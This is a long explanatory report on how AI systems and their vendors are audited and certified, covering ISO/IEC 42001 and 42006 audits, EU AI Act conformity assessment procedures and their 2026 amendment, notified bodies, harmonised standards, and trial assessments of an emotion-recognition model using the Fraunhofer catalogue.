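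The auditors record each nonconformity with the specific requirement it breaches and the evidence for it. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. One missing signature would probably be minor, while a fairness check that nobody had run for a year would probably be major. The auditors may not suggest a cause or a solution, because that would be advising the company they audit.

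Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the vendor has fixed every major nonconformity. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For minor nonconformities, it only has to accept the vendor's plan for fixing them, so a newly certified vendor may still have some to fix.

People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. They review the audit report, the auditors' recommendation and the vendor's response to the findings.

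The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before the renewal year, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits need not cover the whole system, but they always cover internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes. If the lead auditor reaches a positive conclusion, the certifier can keep the certificate in force without a separate independent review and decision, unless there is a major nonconformity or similar problem. Renewal requires another audit of the whole system before the certificate expires.

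Between visits, the vendor must tell the certifier about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include a new owner, new key managers and major changes to processes. They don't include a new model, so a vendor that retrains the CV screener under its existing procedure may have nothing to report. The certifier can make short-notice visits to investigate complaints. It must suspend the certificate if the vendor persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses surveillance audits.

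### Who may audit, and for how long

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, was published in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Certifiers that issued certificates before then worked without the final rules on competence and audit time.

*ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) requires an auditor to have education or training equivalent to university level, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. The auditor also needs at least 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Every auditor must know the basic concepts of AI, and the team as a whole must know all 38 controls and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

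*New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, explains that a team is necessary because one person rarely combines technical, legal, ethical and auditing skills. Even so, the entry requirements are modest. An auditor whose year of AI experience consisted of data-protection reviews could qualify without ever evaluating a model. Lead auditors need experience from at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but until 2027 they can substitute three information-security audits. The exception is understandable because few auditors have experience with a new standard, but it means that some early teams may have had a leader who was new to auditing AI.

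The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not perform their internal audits, even under another name, and it may not outsource the certification audit. It may hold a preliminary meeting or review only to establish the scope and the client's readiness. LRQA advertises "gap analysis" alongside certification, and would have to keep to that limit with any client it also certifies.

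Audit time depends largely on how many people work on AI within the scope, counted as full-time equivalents and including contractors. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, gives these estimates and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006:

| People working on AI | Auditor days: AI producer | Auditor days: developer, provider or user | Auditor days: several roles |
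|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

A producer is responsible for the full life cycle of an AI product. If the CV-screener vendor is a producer with 40 people working on AI, two auditors would each have a little over four days, including report writing. The number of audit days grows much more slowly than the number of people. Five days for ten people is half a day per person, while 13 days for 175 people is about 36 minutes per person, assuming eight-hour days. Some of this difference is reasonable, because much of the work, such as reading the AI policy, takes about as long in a small company as in a large one. But the auditors of a large company have to rely more heavily on their sample. They would also have little time to test a model themselves, which the audit doesn't require.

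### What published certificates cover

In November 2024 Amazon Web Services (AWS) became the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate. Schellman Compliance, an American certifier, issued it, according to AWS News' *AWS achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System accredited certification* (2024). The announced scope was four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use language models from several developers; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Amazon Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, was not on the list, though a customer who read only the headline could easily have assumed it was.

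A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit. Patil, the company's compliance manager, reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that the auditors had no findings, meaning they recorded no failures to meet the standard in the parts of the management system they sampled. This is a good result for the management system, but it does not mean that the four services made no harmful errors that year.

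Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, also issued by Schellman, which ANAB accredits. The announcement describes the certificate as independent validation of the company's framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It names no models or products within the scope, and refers readers to the certificate in the company's online Trust Center. The certificate's entry in a public register, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), has no scope statement. Readers have to consult the certificate itself to find out whether it covers a particular Claude model, or the research that precedes a release.

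Smaller companies have obtained certificates too. Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, sells AI and workforce-management systems to hotels, shops and shipping companies, among others. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reported that the British Assessment Bureau certified it for AI management and information security after a combined audit that found no nonconformities. ISO/IEC 42006 allows combined audits as long as the AI part remains complete and identifiable in the audit report. The article describes Dynascale's business but not the scope of its certificate.

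Other announcements do state a scope, and it can be narrow. BSI's certificate for Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), an American seller of loyalty-programme software, covers the management system behind one portfolio of AI agents. Integral Ad Science, an advertising-measurement company, extended its certificate in 2026 to the AI in two more products, according to its announcement, *IAS Achieves ISO 42001:2023 Recertification for AI Management System*. The company wrote that the certificate demonstrates that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". An audit of a management system can't establish that a product is safe. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to forbid their clients from suggesting that the certificate applies to a product, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

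If a client's announcement of its certificate is vague, a buyer can ask the certifier, which must disclose the certificate's scope and whether it is still valid. The certifier can limit access to this information in exceptional cases, for example for security reasons.

### Accredited certifiers and the number of certificates

Several accreditation bodies now accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2024) announced its first such accreditation, from the Dutch body RvA, in December 2024. UKAS accredited BSI in November 2025, according to a BSI press release on ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). ANAB had also accredited BSI by April 2026. UKAS has also accredited LRQA, and the Italian body Accredia has accredited the French company that provides Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

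In its release, BSI also warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. BSI benefits from that warning because it sells accredited certification, but buyers still need to check a certifier's accreditation.

There is no reliable public count of certificates. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) estimates that roughly 350 organisations were certified in mid-2026, based on unnamed industry compilations, and adds that no official consolidated register exists. ISMS.online put the number at fewer than 500 in early 2026. NovelVista sells training in the standard and ISMS.online sells compliance software, and neither explains how the organisations were counted. In April, BSI (2026) described the total only as "a small number".

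ISO's annual survey is the usual source for certificate counts. GlobalSTD's summary of the 2024 edition, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), gives totals for 16 standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. The newer edition, described in Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, counts accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025. Even a correct total would be hard to interpret, because a certificate for one product counts the same as a certificate for a whole company.

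The few hundred certified organisations include some of the largest AI companies. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and says the certificates of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover parts of their AI operations.

### The dispute over opaque models

Kuch and Kirmes argue that management-system certificates are "the only trust anchor available" for complex, opaque models, whose workings nobody can explain in detail.

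Such a model is hard to predict and to test. A management system can limit the damage, because the company can monitor the model's operating conditions and, to some degree, control its inputs and outputs. Kuch and Kirmes conclude that the management system partly makes up for the missing tests, so buyers have to rely on an accredited certifier's audit of that system.

A management system can cover things that a laboratory test leaves out, such as later versions of the CV screener. A well-run vendor would test each new version, watch for unusual applications, investigate complaints and withdraw a version that went wrong. An auditor can check whether the vendor has such procedures and follows them.

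The word "only" is harder to defend. A laboratory can count a model's errors without understanding how the model reached each answer, as laboratories already do when they measure the false accepts of face-recognition software. A laboratory could submit 299 pairs of applications to the CV screener in the same way. It couldn't issue a widely accepted verdict on fairness, because there is no agreed measure and threshold, but that would be equally true if the vendor used a simple points system that anyone could read. Kuch and Kirmes also recommend monitoring systems in use, which would give buyers a second source of evidence.

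A management system leaves the company to choose the missing threshold. Suppose one vendor sets a maximum shortlisting gap of two percentage points and another allows ten. If both can justify their choice in the risk assessment, measure the gap regularly and act when they exceed their own limit, both could be certified. An applicant would still have good reason to prefer the first vendor's tool.

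*CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper about AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, states the main objection to relying on these certificates: an audit against the standard is a different task from evaluating the AI system, and it does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. A certificate also does not by itself establish compliance with the European Union's AI Act, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes. The Act has its own quality-management standard, EN 18286.

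The audit has some connection to performance, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives of its AI management system. If the vendor's objective is a gap below five points, the auditors should ask for the measurements. But these would normally be the vendor's own figures, and the buyer may never see them. The certificate has to identify the scope and the version of the statement of applicability, but not the company's objectives or results.

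Bologa calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" and thinks it gives corporate customers useful evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI. She adds that it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. The evidence has some value for a buyer choosing between two otherwise similar vendors, since a company that can't show who approved its last model is unlikely to handle a serious failure well.

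Kuch and Kirmes offer no data on whether certified companies cause less harm. A convincing study would compare failures at certified and similar uncertified companies, before and after certification, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. There has been little time to do one. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language-model applications, describes the evidence on adoption as thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Researchers have measured the effects of older certificates such as ISO 9001, but in other industries.

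A certification scheme can also combine the audit with the laboratory test. ISO (2025) states that certification of an AI management system can form part of a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065. In a scheme for CV screeners, the scheme owner could set the maximum shortlisting gap, a laboratory could measure the gap for the current version, and the auditors could check that the vendor repeats the measurement before every release.

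## What European law requires: an analysis of the procedures

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act requires conformity assessment for every AI system it classifies as high-risk. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. One of its procedures combines an audit of the management system with an examination of the product. But in seven of the eight areas of use that it lists as high-risk, the Act lets the provider assess its own system without any outside body. A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

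### From classification to procedure

An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, or because it belongs to a regulated product.

Annex III of the Act lists the eight areas of use, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The CV screener falls under employment. The Act exempts systems in these areas that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might be exempt. The CV screener would not be exempt, because recruiters see only the twenty applicants it scores highest.

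For products, Article 6 sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, such as the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

A notified body is an assessment body that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments under EU law. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission can also write common specifications itself, with the same effect.

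| System | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use other than biometrics, such as the CV screener | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
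| Product under a law in Section A of Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
| Product under a law in Section B of Annex I, such as a car | The product law's own procedure, after lawmakers have added AI requirements to it | Depends on the product law |

A system can fit two rows, for example if a medical device also has a listed use. The provider then follows the procedure in the product law.

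*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires three checks. The vendor of the CV screener verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, training data, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. All three checks are first-party assessment, and nobody outside the company has to see the results before the tool goes on sale.

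The biometric category covers three types of system. Remote identification picks people out at a distance, categorisation sorts them by traits, and emotion recognition infers how they feel. It does not cover software that only confirms a claimed identity, such as the selfie checks that the FIDO Alliance certifies.

Providers of the three listed types can easily lose the option of internal control. Under Article 43, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), a provider needs a notified body if common specifications exist and it has not applied them. It also needs one if the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, though only for the restricted part. Providers may normally choose any notified body, but if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes that role. This is the public authority that otherwise checks products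 already on sale.

### Annex VII, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that looks for banned supporters in a football stadium's camera footage, and it has to use a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure.

The company first applies to a notified body for approval of its quality management system. It submits documents describing the system, a list of the AI products the system covers and the technical documentation for each. It also declares that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one. The notified body then decides whether the system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.

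A second application covers the stadium software itself. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where it needs to, gets full access to the data the company used to train and test the software. It may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the company's own tests, it has to carry out adequate tests itself.

The notified body can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has tried all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. It can run the software on new footage and count the errors without seeing the parameters.

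If the AI system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate with its conclusions and any conditions. Otherwise it refuses and explains why. If the training data is the problem, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the company has to retrain the model before it applies again.

After approval, the notified body periodically audits the company to check that it still follows its quality management system. The notified body may visit the premises where the company develops the software and may retest certified products during an audit. The company must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment.

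This procedure goes much further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which doesn't require anyone to examine a particular product, but it is still mainly a review of the provider's documents and tests. A FIDO laboratory always runs its own test on a new group of people, whereas a notified body has to run one only if the provider's evidence is insufficient. Annex VII also sets no error limit, sample size or interval between audits. Two notified bodies could therefore demand very different amounts of evidence for the same stadium software, unless a standard specifies these details.

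One such standard, prEN 18285, is being drafted. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, the draft describes the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements, and should help notified bodies apply Annex VII consistently.

### Product laws and the gaps between them

For regulated products, the AI Act borrows procedures from laws that were mostly not written with AI in mind. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) works out which procedure applies to which product, because no complete overview existed. All four authors work at DAkkS.

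The analysis used a table with the procedures as rows and the product categories as columns. The categories came from the AI Act and the laws then in Section A of Annex I. A cross meant that a manufacturer could use that procedure for that product, and numbers beside the crosses showed which procedures it had to combine and which were alternatives. The table showed which products need third-party assessment, and therefore which AI components count as high-risk, as well as whether anyone audits the manufacturer's quality management system.

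The list of procedures runs to 31 entries. Sixteen are standard modules that the EU reuses across its product laws, each with a letter from A to H and sometimes a number:

| Module | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer checks its own product and production |
| B | A notified body examines the design or a specimen of the product |
| C | The manufacturer makes sure that later units match the specimen approved under module B |
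| F | A notified body verifies that products conform |
| G | A notified body examines a single unit |
| H | A notified body assesses the manufacturer's full quality system |
| H1 | As in H, and the notified body also examines the design |

Each of the 16 modules is available for at least one product. A lift manufacturer can choose from eight procedures or combinations of procedures. Annex VII of the AI Act largely mirrors module H1, but few of the product laws offer that module.

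Jacobs and colleagues found two main weaknesses. The first is in how the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk. If a product law doesn't require third-party assessment, an AI safety component in the product isn't high-risk under the Act. The manufacturer then avoids both the outside assessment and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

This rule makes some sense for products that can do little harm, but it also exempts some dangerous ones. The Medical Devices Regulation normally requires a notified body to assess class III devices, which pose the highest risk. It waives this requirement for custom-made devices, except class III implants. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment where a mistake could kill the patient. Such software is in class III but isn't an implant, so no notified body has to assess it. The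 medical device rules use other means to keep these products safe, but the AI Act's requirements don't apply to them. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design and think lawmakers probably didn't intend it.

The second weakness was that modules B, C, F and G don't require anyone to audit the manufacturer's quality management system. A notified body could examine one specimen of a toy with an AI safety component, and the manufacturer would then check for itself that the rest of production matched it. Jacobs and colleagues consider this inconclusive for models that keep learning and, as Kuch and Kirmes had argued before, for opaque models. If the way people use a product slowly makes its model more biased, examining a specimen before sale can't reveal that.

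Anyone can confirm that these gaps exist by checking the table against the laws, without having to trust DAkkS. It is harder to judge how much the gaps matter, because the study counts procedures and product categories but does not estimate how many AI products fall into each gap or whether any has caused harm. Custom-made medical software, for instance, could be dangerous in a particular case and still be rare.

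European accreditation bodies recommend which standard a notified body should meet for each procedure. For Annex VII they recommend ISO/IEC 17065, the product certification standard, because the procedure covers more than a management system. Jacobs and colleagues' findings were more favourable here, as they concluded that the recommended standards for assessors mostly suit AI as well. They also warn manufacturers that a CE mark, the label that shows a product may be sold in the EU, does not protect them against product liability.

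### What the 2026 amendment changed

The study appeared on 17 July 2026 and analysed a proposal to amend the Act, although the final amendment already existed. That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment. This conflicts with the regulation's footnotes, which date Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

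The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds the audit that was missing for most products. The new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system for high-risk products under the laws in Section A. It also applies the points of Annex VII on periodic audits after approval. The lawmakers describe the change to this paragraph as a "technical correction", although it adds a new requirement.

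Jacobs and colleagues also criticised the proposal because it would have added the audit but deleted the rules on examining the technical documentation and running extra tests. A notified body could then have approved a product under module H after looking only at the organisation. The final text keeps those rules, so this criticism no longer applies.

The amendment does not fix the problem with classification. An AI component in a product is still high-risk only if the product law requires third-party assessment, so custom-made medical software stays outside the rules. The amendment also narrows the category. AI that people use solely for convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product also no longer qualifies if it needs third-party assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference. These exclusions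 are sensible, but the amendment still does not bring in the dangerous products that the rules already missed.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The amended AI Act suggests that an AI component in such a product can still be high-risk. It states that a high-risk classification doesn't take away the manufacturer's option to rely on harmonised standards, which would be unnecessary if such products were never high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues had already argued for this reading, because another paragraph of the Act would otherwise have had no purpose. The old text, read literally, suggested the opposite, since no third party was strictly required. To skip the notified body, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. It is unclear who would then audit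 its quality management system, because the rules for that audit are written for a notified body and this manufacturer doesn't have one.

The amendment does not change the internal control procedure. The vendor of the CV screener must keep monitoring its tool after sale, but Annex VI requires the vendor to verify its quality management system only once and does not require surveillance by an outside body. Under the amendment, a toy with an AI safety component receives more outside scrutiny than software that decides which applicants a recruiter sees.

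### Machinery

Lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Most of the Act therefore no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under that regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

Jacobs and colleagues identified the Machinery Regulation as one of the few product laws that deal with machine learning. It requires third-party assessment if a safety function relies on a system that changes its own behaviour through machine learning, and that rule stays. But the new audit of the quality management system is in an article of the AI Act that no longer covers machinery. The amendment requires the Commission to carry over the duty to have such a system into the Machinery Regulation's health and safety requirements,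 but doesn't mention the assessment procedures. A manufacturer that chooses modules B and C might therefore need a quality management system that no notified body audits, a gap that lawmakers closed for the other products.

### When the rules apply

Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

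| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws already offer equal protection, so that certain AI Act requirements need not apply in full |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for listed uses, including biometrics and the CV screener |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
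| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for AI in regulated products; the new machinery requirements must apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

Systems already on the market get an exemption that could last for years. If the vendor sells the CV screener before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's explanatory recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so later customers can buy the same unassessed version. The vendor therefore has a reason to release early and then avoid calling any change significant.

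### Who may act as a notified body

In March 2026, the Dutch accreditation body RvA granted DEKRA, the German testing and certification company, the first accreditation for assessing biometric systems under the AI Act, covering all three types of biometric system. DEKRA announced that it was "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" of such systems, and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* called the company the first officially authorised organisation.

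Even an accredited company must go through notification before it can issue certificates under Annex VII. It applies to the notifying authority in its country, which checks its independence, competence, staff and insurance before notifying the Commission and the other member states. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, the Commission and member states have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. The company may start work only if nobody objects in that time, or if the Commission later decides that the authorisation is justified. Accreditation is therefore optional and mainly makes the process faster.

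*Article 35* requires the European Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies, with each body's identification number and the activities it may perform. The maker of the stadium software should look for DEKRA on this list before it applies, since neither a press release nor an accreditation certificate can replace an entry. DEKRA's announcement also urged manufacturers to get certified before August 2026, a deadline that has since moved to December 2027.

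The entry must also cover the right kind of AI. The amendment introduced a list of codes that define what a notified body may assess. Some codes identify the product law or the type of biometric system, and others identify the technology, such as machine learning that processes images, generative AI or agents. For the stadium software, the provider would look for a body with the codes for remote identification and for image and video processing. The codes are more precise than a general claim of competence in AI, although a code for all generative AI still covers a very wide range of systems.

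Many future notified bodies already assess medical devices, lifts or other products. The amendment lets a body seek designation under both the AI Act and a product law through a single application and a unified assessment, if the product law also allows this. A body designated under several product laws in Section A needs to apply for AI Act designation only once.

Existing notified bodies may also temporarily assess high-risk AI in their own product area without a separate AI Act designation, if their independence and competence were checked against the relevant parts of the Act as part of their existing notification. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. A body that applies on the last day would have those six months to obtain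 its designation before manufacturers legally need it.

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that the timetable will work. Taylor (2025) had already reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB was warning of a shortage of organisations to review AI devices. In a statement on the political agreement that preceded the amendment, Team-NB complained that almost two years available for setting up national designation procedures had gone largely unused. Its members would benefit from simpler designation, but the amendment's recitals also acknowledge delays in setting up the national assessment framework.

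The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is now responsible for third-party assessments of a few high-risk systems before they go on sale. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but they also include systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The provider applies to the Commission rather than directly to a notified body. The Commission must then entrust the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf, and the provider pays for it.

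This new role will probably apply to few products. For systems built on a company's own model, the amendment excludes AI related to regulated products, and most listed uses don't need third-party assessment, so mostly biometrics remains. For example, if a model developer sold a CV screener based on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise the screener, but the developer would still do the conformity assessment.

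### The missing standards

Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into specifications an engineer can follow. They also affect who does the assessment, because a provider of biometric software can choose to assess its own system, under the procedure called internal control, only if it has applied the standards in full.

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act standards. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, was the first of these standards to receive legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

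EN 18286 specifies how to set up and maintain the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over the life cycle of an AI system, for use in any sector. If the vendor of the CV screener follows the standard, authorities will presume that its quality management system complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

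CEN-CENELEC's quality management standard gives providers a much clearer route to compliance, but only for quality management. Standards for risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other requirements were still in development in October. They may describe how to choose and document a limit without setting one, as the ISO/IEC guide on AI quality does.

A provider of biometric AI that wants to use internal control has to apply standards or common specifications for the requirements on the AI system itself. EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation instead, so if the high-risk rules applied today, the maker of the stadium software would have to go to a notified body. Under the amended rules for products, a toy manufacturer would also have to go to one, even if it followed every toy safety standard.

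In 2021, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that AI-specific notified bodies might never be needed. Of the uses listed in the draft, only biometric systems could require one, and their providers could avoid using one once suitable standards existed.

The final Act keeps that mechanism, and the amendment did not change it, so they were right about how the law works. They may have been too optimistic about the standards. The biometric rules start to apply in a year, and CEN and CENELEC have already missed two deadlines. Unless the remaining standards or common specifications arrive in time, providers of new biometric systems will need notified bodies at first. They could later stop needing them, because a provider that fully applies the standards can return to internal control.

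The prediction doesn't extend to all regulated products. Manufacturers of ordinary class III medical devices need a notified body even if they follow standards, so bodies designated under the AI Act will have work there whatever happens to biometrics. Most of that work will probably go to organisations that already assess medical devices. DEKRA and BSI have both obtained accreditation for biometric AI and are entering that market, but the next few standards could make third-party assessment optional there.

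## Trial assessments of real AI systems

While CEN and CENELEC were still writing standards for the AI Act, several teams tried to assess real AI systems using whatever criteria they could find. Such trials are rarer than the number of published methods suggests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover whole AI systems, counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and more than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. Teams that carried out assessments can at least report what access they had, how long the work took and which questions they couldn't answer.

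### The Fraunhofer catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is a detailed catalogue of assessment criteria for developers who want to build trustworthy AI and for assessors who examine it. The German original dates from July 2021, three years before the AI Act entered into force.

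The assessor starts with a profile of the AI application that describes what it does, where people will use it and how it is built. The rest of the catalogue covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

An assessor of the CV screener would start with the protection requirements analysis, estimating how much damage a failure could do in each dimension. An unfair ranking could keep people from getting jobs, so fairness needs close examination. Each dimension then splits into risk areas. Reliability has five, including performance in standard cases, robustness and uncertainty estimation.

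In each risk area, the vendor analyses the risk and sets an objective, such as similar shortlisting rates for women and men. It chooses a criterion for meeting the objective, perhaps a gap of at most five percentage points. Then it documents its measures under four headings: the data, the AI component, the software around that component, and operation. For the CV screener, the measures might be a balanced set of training applications, a correction during training, an interface that also shows recruiters some lower-ranked applicants, and a monthly measurement of the gap.

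The assessor judges whether the measures are good enough for that risk area, summarises the dimension, and then weighs the six dimensions against one another. The dimensions can conflict. For example, the vendor needs to know each applicant's sex to measure the gap, but might prefer not to store it for data protection reasons.

The assessment produces a written argument that a reader can follow and dispute, but the argument is only as strict as the criteria. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that software for analysing job applications needs different requirements from software that inspects car bodies. The catalogue therefore lets whoever applies it set the limits, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes an attempt at a more specific certification scheme, based on 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. Because the laws and standards did not specify which methods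 to use, the scheme's developers identified 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as transparency and reliability, from which an assessor still has to choose.

Luciano Floridi and colleagues at Oxford and Bologna published another early procedure, *capAI*, in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. It mainly helps a provider assess its own system. The provider reviews the system at each stage from design to retirement, fills in a datasheet for the EU's public database, and can publish a scorecard for customers.

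### An art installation that reads faces

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes a trial of the Fraunhofer catalogue on RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A visitor stands in front of a film about a riot while a webcam photographs their face. Software called EmoPy classifies the expression, and the result determines how the film continues.

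The three researchers had EmoPy's source code, several articles, a video and a talk by the artist, and the lead developer answered some questions. They did not have the model used in the installation, which nobody had published, so they assumed it was EmoPy's standard network, trained to recognise anger, fear, calm and surprise.

The researchers rated the risk as medium in four dimensions and low in the other two, and examined two of the medium ones, reliability and fairness. They judged that reliability could be certified after better testing and documentation. EmoPy failed on fairness because its developers had defined neither a measure of fairness nor the groups to compare. For the same reason, the researchers calculated no fairness figures, as they explain in a shorter workshop paper, *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (2025). In a normal certification, the developers would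 have received these findings and fixed the problems. EmoPy's developers had stopped working on it years earlier, so the assessment could only end in a pass or a fail.

Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough but slow to complete, with some questions that nearly repeated others. They also noted that an assessor can complete it from documents alone, without opening the code. This suits companies with trade secrets, but it means the assessor depends on what the developers chose to write down.

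In January 2026 the same researchers published a second attempt, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in which they also acted as developers. They rebuilt the EmoPy network, tested and improved it, and went through the catalogue again for reliability and fairness.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Original images in the dataset | 20,940 | 23,630 |
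| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Confidence here is the share the network assigns to its chosen answer when it divides 100% among the four emotions. An even split would give each emotion 25%, so 27% is close to no preference. Entropy measures how even the split is. Its maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.386, and the rebuilt network's entropy was very close to that.

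The researchers had not noticed this problem in the first attempt, when they relied on published accuracy figures. They conclude that testing can find defects that a review of documents misses. That is surely right, but this example supports it less strongly than it seems to. The rebuilt network was correct 54% of the time, twice as often as its confidence implied. Its training method rewarded the relative pattern of the outputs and ignored their size, so there was little reason to expect the confidence figures to mean much. The improved network may be overconfident. It is correct only 68% of the time, while its average confidence is 78.7%, if that figure covers all test images. An assessor should check whether confidence matches accuracy, because higher confidence isn't necessarily better.

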